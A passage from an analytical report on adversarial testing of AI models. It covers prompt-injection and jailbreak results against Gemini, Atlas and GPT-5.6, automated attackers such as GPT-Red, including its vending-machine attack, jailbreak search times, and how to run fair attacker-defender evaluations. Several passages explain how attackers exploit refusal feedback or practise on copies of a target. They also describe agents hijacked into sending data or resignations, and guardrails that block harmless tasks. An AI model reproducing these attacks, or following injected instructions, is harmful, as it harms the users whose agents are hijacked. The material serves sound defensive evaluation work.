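Shi and colleagues report an average reduction of about 47%, which matches the mean of the six falls in percentage points. But an attacker who picks the best method for each tool loses 46 points on email and only 5 on the calendar. The search also didn't clearly take longer, since TAP found its best calendar attack in 2,160 queries, half as many as it had needed against Gemini 2.0.

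The 18% and 94.6% figures are not directly comparable, because the old prompts covered five tools and three kinds of private data, while the higher figure is for one tool and one kind of data. Gemini 2.5 was also a more capable model, which the researchers think helped the attacks written in ordinary language. In tests going back to early 2024, they found that models better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack.

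Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5 cut TAP's success rate in the calendar tests from 94.6% to 6.2%. With the same warning, the rate on Gemini 2.0 was 10.8%, so most of the protection came from the warning and a little from the retraining. All of these tests were on the model alone, and the public versions of Gemini have further safeguards.

### OpenAI's updates to Atlas

Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, includes an agent that can read pages, click and type for the user. In October 2025, within days of Atlas's launch, Fortune (2025) reported that users had demonstrated successful prompt injections against it, including one that used the computer's clipboard.

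OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes an update loop built around an automated attacker that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning. The attacker proposes an injection, and a simulator runs the browser agent on it and returns all of the agent's actions and private reasoning. The attacker revises the injection and retries several times before settling on a final version. When it finds a new kind of attack, OpenAI trains a new version of the agent against it and looks for improvements to the surrounding safeguards.

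OpenAI had already sent one such update to all Atlas users. As an example of what the attacker could find, it showed an email that made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply.

The post gives no success rates from before or after the update, so it is evidence that OpenAI found attacks and responded to them, but not that Atlas became harder to attack by any particular amount. OpenAI reports that its attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human red teaming or in outside reports, which suggests that the attacker can find a wide range of attacks. But users are protected only if the internal search finds the attacks outsiders will use before the outsiders do, and OpenAI published no figure for that.

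By the following March, OpenAI was putting more weight on limiting the damage from attacks that succeed. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an injected email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that worked in half of tests with one user request. It also describes Safe Url, a safeguard that checks whether an agent is about to send information from the conversation to a third party and, if so, asks the user to confirm or blocks the transmission. The check also covers the pages that Atlas opens. Rewording an injection shouldn't be enough to get around the check, since it depends on where information is going and not on how the injection is worded, but again OpenAI published no success rates.

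OpenAI published figures in July 2026 in *GPT‑Red* (2026), which describes a stronger automated attacker. OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play against a range of defending models, and it could break nearly all of them, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. Only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections succeeded against the flagship version, GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rate of one family of attacks fell from more than 95% against GPT-5.1 to less than 10%. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct injections, the new model failed one-sixth as often as the best model from four months earlier.

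OpenAI made these measurements itself, and the defender had moved last. GPT-Red can revise an attack during the test, which makes the test harder than a replay of old attacks. But GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, and OpenAI does not report retraining GPT-Red against the finished model. Gemini 2.5 also looked strong until DeepMind ran a new search for attacks against it. In the Anthropic benchmark described earlier, 3.1% of single attack attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. That benchmark and OpenAI's test are too different to compare directly, but the 0.05% figure clearly doesn't hold for every attacker.

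### How long experts need to find a jailbreak

Success rates are of little use for comparing versions that experts can always break eventually, but the work needed to break each version can be measured instead. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute does this for universal jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden requests. The Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

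The Institute compared two systems released six months apart, using requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first and more than seven hours to break the second, roughly 40 times as long. The Institute doesn't name the systems or say that they came from the same developer, so the comparison may not show progress in a single product. The expert broke the first system with a weakness that was already public but had to invent a new jailbreak for the second, so part of the 40-fold gap is the difference between looking up an attack and devising one. The second result is still an improvement, because the expert could not rely on a published attack.

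Defences have improved unevenly across types of misuse. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Institute researcher Davies (2025) reports that jailbreaking took about five hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. The Decoder reports that the Institute developed a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 for malicious cyber requests in six hours. According to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 documentation, as reported by the security vendor Penligent, every round of Institute testing up to launch produced universal cyber jailbreaks, some of them within hours. However, the testers had extensive inside access that an ordinary attacker would lack.

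*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates vary more than a hundredfold between models. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. This need not conflict with the Institute's results on GPT-5.6, since the kind of access and the harms tested both affect the cost.

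Making attacks more expensive can be progress even if attackers eventually break every version, because they differ in how much they can spend. Suppose an expert's time costs $200 an hour. If one system takes 10 minutes to jailbreak and another takes seven hours, the attacks cost about $33 and $1,400. Someone who expects to gain $500 from misusing the model would attack the first system but not the second. An attack success rate measured with an unlimited budget would be 100% for both systems, so it would not show this difference. The UK AI Security Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours.

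The main objection is that only one person has to pay to find a jailbreak. Once it is published, everyone else needs only the time it takes to copy it, as was the case for the first of the Institute's two systems. The $1,400 then buys access for thousands of people. How much protection a higher search cost gives therefore depends on how long a jailbreak keeps working after its discovery and on whether those who find it share it.

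The Institute makes the more modest argument that strong safeguards can delay the point at which a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available, giving governments and others time to prepare. The delay is temporary because models without comparable safeguards will eventually reach the same capability.

### What an update or a refusal gives away

A defence can also shorten the attacker's next search. When a software company publishes a patch, attackers can compare the old and new programs to find the flaw, as rivals could in the Cyber Grand Challenge. Users who install the patch are safe from that flaw, but those who delay may be in more danger than before.

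When a model runs only on the provider's computers, outsiders can't compare its code before and after an update, and the provider can replace the old version for everyone at once. Outsiders can still get a rough idea of what the update covered by resending old attacks and noting which ones have stopped working. Models that people can download are harder to secure than ordinary software. The developer can't patch copies it no longer hosts, as the UK AI Security Institute points out, so an attacker can keep using the old version indefinitely.

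Refusals are informative too. Information theory measures how much an observer learns from an outcome in bits, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If the possible outcomes have probabilities *p*ᵢ, the average is

−sum over *i* of *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

If 1% of attempts succeed and the attacker sees only success or failure, each attempt yields about 0.08 bits of information on average, because failure is the expected result. If the error message also identifies which of three safeguards blocked the attempt, and each blocks 33% of attempts, the average rises to about 1.65 bits, some 20 times as much. Not all of that information will help, but the attacker knows which safeguard to work on.

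Shi and colleagues ran into this difference when they adapted TAP to prompt injection. Success or failure alone gave the search too little information, so they scored how close each response came to the wanted tool call. A response that made the call but left out the passport number counted as a failure, but its score indicated that the attack was close to succeeding. A safeguard that withholds such partial responses would make this kind of search harder. But when refusals are vague, a user whose harmless request is blocked can't tell what to change.

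OpenAI hides its models' full reasoning from outside users but lets its own attacker read it, which gives that attacker an advantage. But an outsider with a good enough copy of the target can get plentiful feedback by practising on the copy. OpenAI demonstrated this on an AI-run vending machine in its office. GPT-Red first worked on a simulated version, where it could watch the agent's tool calls, and then sent its attack to the real one. It achieved all three of its assigned goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordering a new item worth over $100 and offering it at the same price, and cancelling another customer's order.

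Defenders, like attackers, can learn from failed attacks if they monitor for them. OpenAI says that it uses techniques seen in real attacks to update its defences, so an attacker who practises on the live system may help to improve the next version.

### Response time and exposure

How long an attack keeps working depends on how quickly the provider responds. Zrnic and colleagues' theory already suggests that the side that updates faster gains the follower's advantage, and a simple calculation shows how much speed can matter. Suppose a provider updates its system every *T* hours, and each update stops every attack in use. An attacker starts again at once and needs *S* hours to find a new one. If *S* is less than *T*, a working attack exists for this share of the time:

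1 − *S*/*T*

If *S* is at least *T*, the share is zero. The next table uses the Institute's two search times and a hypothetical one of 100 hours.

| Time between updates | 10-minute search | 7-hour search | 100-hour search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 99.98% | 99% | 86% |
| 7 days | 99.9% | 96% | 40% |
| 1 day | 99.3% | 71% | 0% |
| 8 hours | 98% | 12.5% | 0% |

Increasing the time needed to find a working attack from 10 minutes to seven hours barely reduces users' exposure if the defences are updated monthly, because a working attack still exists 99% of the time. The same increase removes most of the exposure if the defences are updated every eight hours.

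Exposure here means that somebody has a working attack, not that every user is attacked. The calculation favours the defender in one respect, because real updates often leave close variants of an attack working, and an attacker who only has to adjust the last attack needs much less than *S*. Several groups searching at once would also find a new attack sooner than one group would.

A provider doesn't have to wait for a scheduled release. If it instead responds to each attack, and takes *D* hours from the attack's first use to a working fix, the exposed share is

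*D*/(*S* + *D*)

If attackers need seven hours to find each new attack and the defender takes seven hours to fix it, users are exposed half the time. They are exposed 77% of the time if the fix takes a day, and 96% if it takes a week. Finding attacks internally, as OpenAI is trying to do, can reduce this exposure by closing some weaknesses before anyone exploits them.

Retraining a filter may take less time than learning about a new jailbreak. In the *Rapid Response* experiments, one example of a jailbreak was enough to update a filter, but somebody had to notice that example first. Outside researchers often notice jailbreaks, and AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues that they need better channels for reporting what they find. Every day a report goes unread adds to *D*.

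It also takes time to find out whether a fix has worked. After the Institute broke GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, OpenAI made several updates, but The Decoder reports that the Institute could not verify how effective the result was. If the fix failed, nobody outside OpenAI would have known that the exposure continued. Withdrawing the system is the surest quick response. According to AI Frontiers, the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch because of an alleged jailbreak limited to cyber requests. This would have stopped both the attack and every legitimate use.

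## How can an exercise be run so that its result does not depend on who moved last?

Measuring the attack success rate just after one side updates favours that side, whether it is the attacker or the defender. Even if every round pairs the latest attacker with the latest defender, which may seem fairer, those results alone can't show whether either side has improved.

### Progress and circling can look the same

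Suppose an organiser saves three versions of an attacker, A1 to A3, and three of a defender, D1 to D3. A cross-play table gives the result of every attacker against every defender. The two invented examples below show the share of battles in which the attack succeeds.

| Both sides improve | D1 | D2 | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| A2 | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| A3 | 80% | 60% | 40% |

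| Both sides go in circles | D1 | D2 | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 40% | 10% | 70% |
| A2 | 70% | 40% | 10% |
| A3 | 10% | 70% | 40% |

In both exercises, the attacker wins 40% of the battles between versions from the same round. In the improving exercise, each new version does better than the one before it against every opponent. In the circling exercise, D2 stops most of A1's attacks, but they work again on D3. A2 can beat D1, but A3 can't. Every row and column of the circling table averages 40%, so no version is better overall than any other.

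Both sides change between one diagonal cell and the next, so a constant 40% doesn't show whether either has improved. Comparisons within a column or a row are more informative because a column keeps the defender the same and a row keeps the attacker the same. The organiser must also include early enough opponents. In the circling exercise, D3 concedes 10% to A2 and 40% to A3, while D2 concedes 40% and 70% to the same attackers. If D3 were tested only against those two, it would look like an improvement, and the tester would miss the 70% that it concedes to A1.

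The diagonal also leaves out what happens within a round. If the attacker updates first, A2 faces D1 and wins 60% of battles in the improving exercise and 70% in the circling one. D2 then brings the rate back to 40% in both.

Tava avoided the problem of changing opponents by testing every version of the attacker against the same untrained defender. Over 24 updates, the co-trained attacker's success rate rose from 4% to 84%, so it had clearly improved. Near the end, its success rate was only 57% to 65% against the defender it was training with, so that defender had probably improved somewhat too, although the two tests used different goals.

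### Tests against earlier opponents

Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed a test of this kind in 1995 while evolving simulated pursuers and evaders. After a run ended, they took the best individual from each generation and played it against the best opponents from its own and every earlier generation. They plotted the results as a grid of shaded cells, expecting steady progress to produce a smooth change in shading and cycling to produce diagonal bands. Testing attackers against earlier defenders in this way, and defenders against earlier attackers, fills both halves of a cross-play table.

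Real plots are often harder to read. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, found 22 published plots. Eight showed progress and four showed no progress. The other ten had an irregular patchwork they call tartan, and none had regular bands. They then evolved players of rock-paper-scissors and got the expected bands when the cycle was regular. But irregular cycling and random drift could both produce tartan, so the pattern doesn't identify the cause. They recommend also looking at what the players did, such as how often the best ones chose rock. In an AI exercise, the organiser could record which attack methods each version used.

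Even a table that shows steady progress covers only the opponents that the organiser saved. Simione and Nolfi (2019) distinguish local progress (against current opponents), historical progress (against old ones) and global progress (against new ones). They wrote that experiments in competitive co-evolution had not yet shown long-term global progress. Kumar and colleagues later found some evidence of it, in the form of rising scores against unfamiliar human-written programs. In Go, the retrained defender made historical progress by beating its earlier attackers, but it still often lost to a new one.

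### Training a fresh attacker against the final defender

A more direct test of the final defender is its exploitability, which *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) defines as a strategy's performance against its worst-case opponent. In the two-filter game, that opponent succeeds 70% of the time against filter B and 45% against the defender's best mixture. Calculating exploitability exactly requires checking every possible course of play, which is impossible in large games. Timbers and colleagues therefore trained an opponent to find the best response it could. Their method approached the exact answer in small games, and in large ones the trained opponent learned to exploit strong programs, including a version of DeepMind's AlphaZero.

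To apply this to an AI exercise, the organiser freezes the final defender and trains a new attacker against it alone. This is an easier learning problem than co-training because the opponent does not change. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), a study of the bluffing game Liar's Poker, could therefore use a small network for the new opponent. It trained a separate opponent for each position at the table, in case position affected the result.

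The organiser can also train a fresh defender against the final attacker. Let *x* be the final defence, *y* the final attack and *v* the value of the game when both sides can randomise. Then

min over *x′* of *f*(*x′*, *y*) ≤ *v* ≤ max over *y′* of *f*(*x*, *y′*)

The left side is the success rate after the defender responds to the final attack, and the right side is the rate after the attacker responds to the final defence. The inequality holds because the best defence against any attack limits its success rate to at most *v*, while the best attack against any defence succeeds at a rate of at least *v*. If the two-filter exercise ends with filter B and attack b, the range runs from 20% to 70%. Publishing both ends gives readers the result for either order of play, and the 50-point gap shows how much that order matters.

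The gap is zero only at equilibrium. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023) used exploitability to measure how far mixtures of attacking and defending language models were from equilibrium.

Training may not find the best response. The fresh attacker's measured success rate is then too low, and the success rate against the fresh defender is too high, so the measured range is too narrow. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) makes the same point about the seven-player board game Diplomacy. A trained opponent scored at least 54% against one agent, where an equal share would be 14.3%, but a better opponent might have scored more.

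The choice of fresh attacker can also affect which defender looks best. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) tested agents against opponents that used only a few samples to find a response. Two of its new training methods produced agents that were less exploitable than an agent trained by supervised learning. The advantage was less clear against the strongest opponents the researchers could find.

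An organiser should therefore try several attackers. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) describes four attacker training runs in a simulated network, of which the researchers kept the best. The trained attackers did significantly more damage than fixed ones. Those rewarded for progress towards their goal also achieved more of that goal than one that wasn't, so a poorly chosen reward can make a defender look strong.

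### Crediting a defence only for what it stopped

An attack success rate doesn't show whether the defence blocked the failed attacks or the model behind it refused them without help. *ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes a platform, the Adversarial Co-Evolution Arena, that separates these cases. Any attacker and any defence can connect to it without revealing how they work. They compete over a target chatbot that holds invented secrets such as account numbers.

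In each round, the attacker writes a message and the defence blocks it, allows it or rewrites it. The target replies even if the defence blocked the message, but the platform then withholds the reply and only scores it, to measure how strong the blocked attack was. If the defence allowed the message, it may still filter the reply. A language model judges the result and can check any apparent leak against the list of secrets, so an account number that the target made up doesn't count as a leak.

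ACEA then records whether the defence blocked the message, the defence altered the reply, the target refused on its own, or the attack succeeded. The defence rate is the share of rounds in which the attacker got nothing. The attributed defence rate counts only the rounds in which the defence blocked or filtered something. In one 30-round battle, a deliberately minimal defence had a defence rate of 1.000 and an attributed rate of 0.000, because it blocked nothing and the target refused all 30 attacks. A run with a different target gave the same result. Another defence blocked all six attacks and scored 1.000 on both measures.

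The attributed rate can still overstate the defence's effect, because it includes blocked attacks that the target would have refused anyway. ACEA's continuous defence score is stricter because it measures how much less harmful the delivered output was than the raw output. But a blocked reply is hypothetical, and if the defence rewrites a message, the platform never tests the original.

The target had the largest effect on the results. With the same attacker and weak defence, attacks succeeded in 0% of rounds against one target and 70% against the smallest one. To measure what a filter contributes, an organiser therefore needs a target against which attacks sometimes succeed. ACEA also tests one attacker against one defence at a time, so the organiser would have to build a cross-play table from separate battles.

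### What an exercise should report

The following items would let readers separate the effects of move order, repetition and learning.

1. The result after each side's move, together with the results for a fresh attacker and a fresh defender. Otherwise, whoever chooses when to measure can choose which side looks better.

2. The full curve by round, from several complete runs. One figure can't show whether success was still rising when the exercise ended. Three runs of one ACEA pairing gave success rates of 20%, 0% and 20%. If every round had an independent 13% chance of success, 30 failures in a row would happen only about 1% of the time. Rounds in the same run therefore probably tend to succeed or fail together, and adding more of them is no substitute for starting again.

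3. What each side sees and remembers. Man, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *FORK*, studied guardrails that check an AI agent's actions and explain their refusals. Explanations based on hand-written rules raised the attack success rate to 39.3%, compared with 30.3% for a guardrail that gave no explanation, because the attacker could read them too. Memory can also carry over between tests. Shen and colleagues reset the attacker's memory before each pairing so that the order of pairings would not affect the results.

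4. A control without memory, in which the attacker gets the same number of attempts but no record of earlier ones. Without it, readers can't tell learning from repetition. OpenAI compared an attacker that could refine its attack after each query with one that made independent tries. With equal numbers of queries, the attacker that could refine its work succeeded on more test cases, and its advantage was greatest when it had many queries.

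5. Runs with one side frozen, to show which side's learning caused a change. The organiser should test the resulting defenders on the same outside attacks, because CoDeL's experiments showed that a defender can reach 0% against a frozen attacker by learning its particular attacks.

6. Results against unseen opponents. *PoolFlip* cites earlier findings that training carries over best to opponents within the range of those already met, so some test opponents should fall outside that range. *Active Attacks* (2025) trains a model on 1,024 prompts from one attack method and tests it on prompts from others. The same design could reveal a defence that has learned only one method.

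7. A stopping rule fixed beforehand. ACEA lets the operator end a battle after a streak of wins. If an attack succeeds 20% of the time, the defender still has about a 93% chance of winning ten rounds in a row at some point in 100 rounds. Stopping there and reporting only the last ten would give a success rate of zero. Tava chose two main measurements for update 12 in advance and labelled later ones exploratory. This matters because the large difference in attack diversity at update 12 had almost gone by update 24.

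8. Usefulness for ordinary users, because a defender that refuses everything has no exploitability at all. Man and colleagues pair each harmful goal with a harmless one in the same setting, so the guardrail can't do well merely by recognising the type of task. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) likewise reports how often its co-trained model answers harmless requests, along with its scores for knowledge, reasoning and following instructions.

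### When a one-shot test is enough

A static test can show that a defence is weak but not that it is strong. If its fixed attack succeeds 60% of the time, an attacker who may choose any attack can do at least as well by using that one. If the fixed attack succeeds 1% of the time, another attack might still succeed 90% of the time. A developer with many candidate defences can therefore use static tests to reject the obviously weak ones before running longer tests on the rest.

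They also suit regression testing, which checks that an update has not brought back an old fault. In the circling exercise, replaying A1's attacks on D3 would probably have exposed the problem before release. Training a new attacker cannot replace this check, because it can miss an old attack that still works, as happened with two of the defences that Google DeepMind tested on Gemini.

A single attempt can also be realistic if the attacker has only one chance and gets no feedback. But if that attacker could practise on the same model elsewhere, the organiser should allow for practice before the final attempt.

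Static tests mislead when a developer treats a low attack success rate as evidence of general robustness. Man and colleagues tested an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a guardrail. Of the fixed attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark, 0.1% succeeded. In their own adaptive test, which takes most of its scenarios from AgentDojo, the attacker succeeded in 66.3% of the scenarios where it tried to hijack another user's task. The adaptive attacker had five attempts per scenario and could alter the user's messages as well as the tool results, so the attacker's learning explains only part of the difference.

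The static test was also misleading about the guardrails. One guardrail, TS-Guard, had almost nothing to stop on AgentDojo, and it reduced the share of harmless tasks the agent completed when there was no attack from 87.6% to 78.4%. It therefore seemed to make the agent less useful without making it safer. In the adaptive test, it lowered the attack success rate from 66.3% to 47.9%, which is a real benefit but still leaves the agent easy to hijack.

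Static tests may sometimes rank defences correctly even when they underestimate the risk. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) reports that all its network defenders did significantly worse against an unseen attacker trained by reinforcement learning, but the best defender stayed the same. A developer would therefore have chosen the same defender without testing against the trained attacker. One case doesn't justify relying on static rankings in general, especially if developers have tuned some of the defences on the test.

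Adaptive tests take much more running time. With 30 battles per cell, a measured success rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, even if the battles are independent. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 370 battles per cell, or 37,000 for a table with ten versions of each side. At seven minutes per battle, slightly more than the average in Jain and colleagues' experiments, that is about 4,300 hours of running time, though many battles could run at once.

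Most updates don't need the whole table. Playing only the newest attacker and the newest defender against all ten opposing versions fills 19 cells instead of 100. Twenty battles per cell are enough to notice an old attack whose success rate has jumped from 10% to 70%, so the total falls to 380 battles, or about 44 hours. A developer could replay recorded attacks after every change, run this smaller set of battles before each release, and train a fresh attacker before claiming that the defence withstands adaptive attacks.
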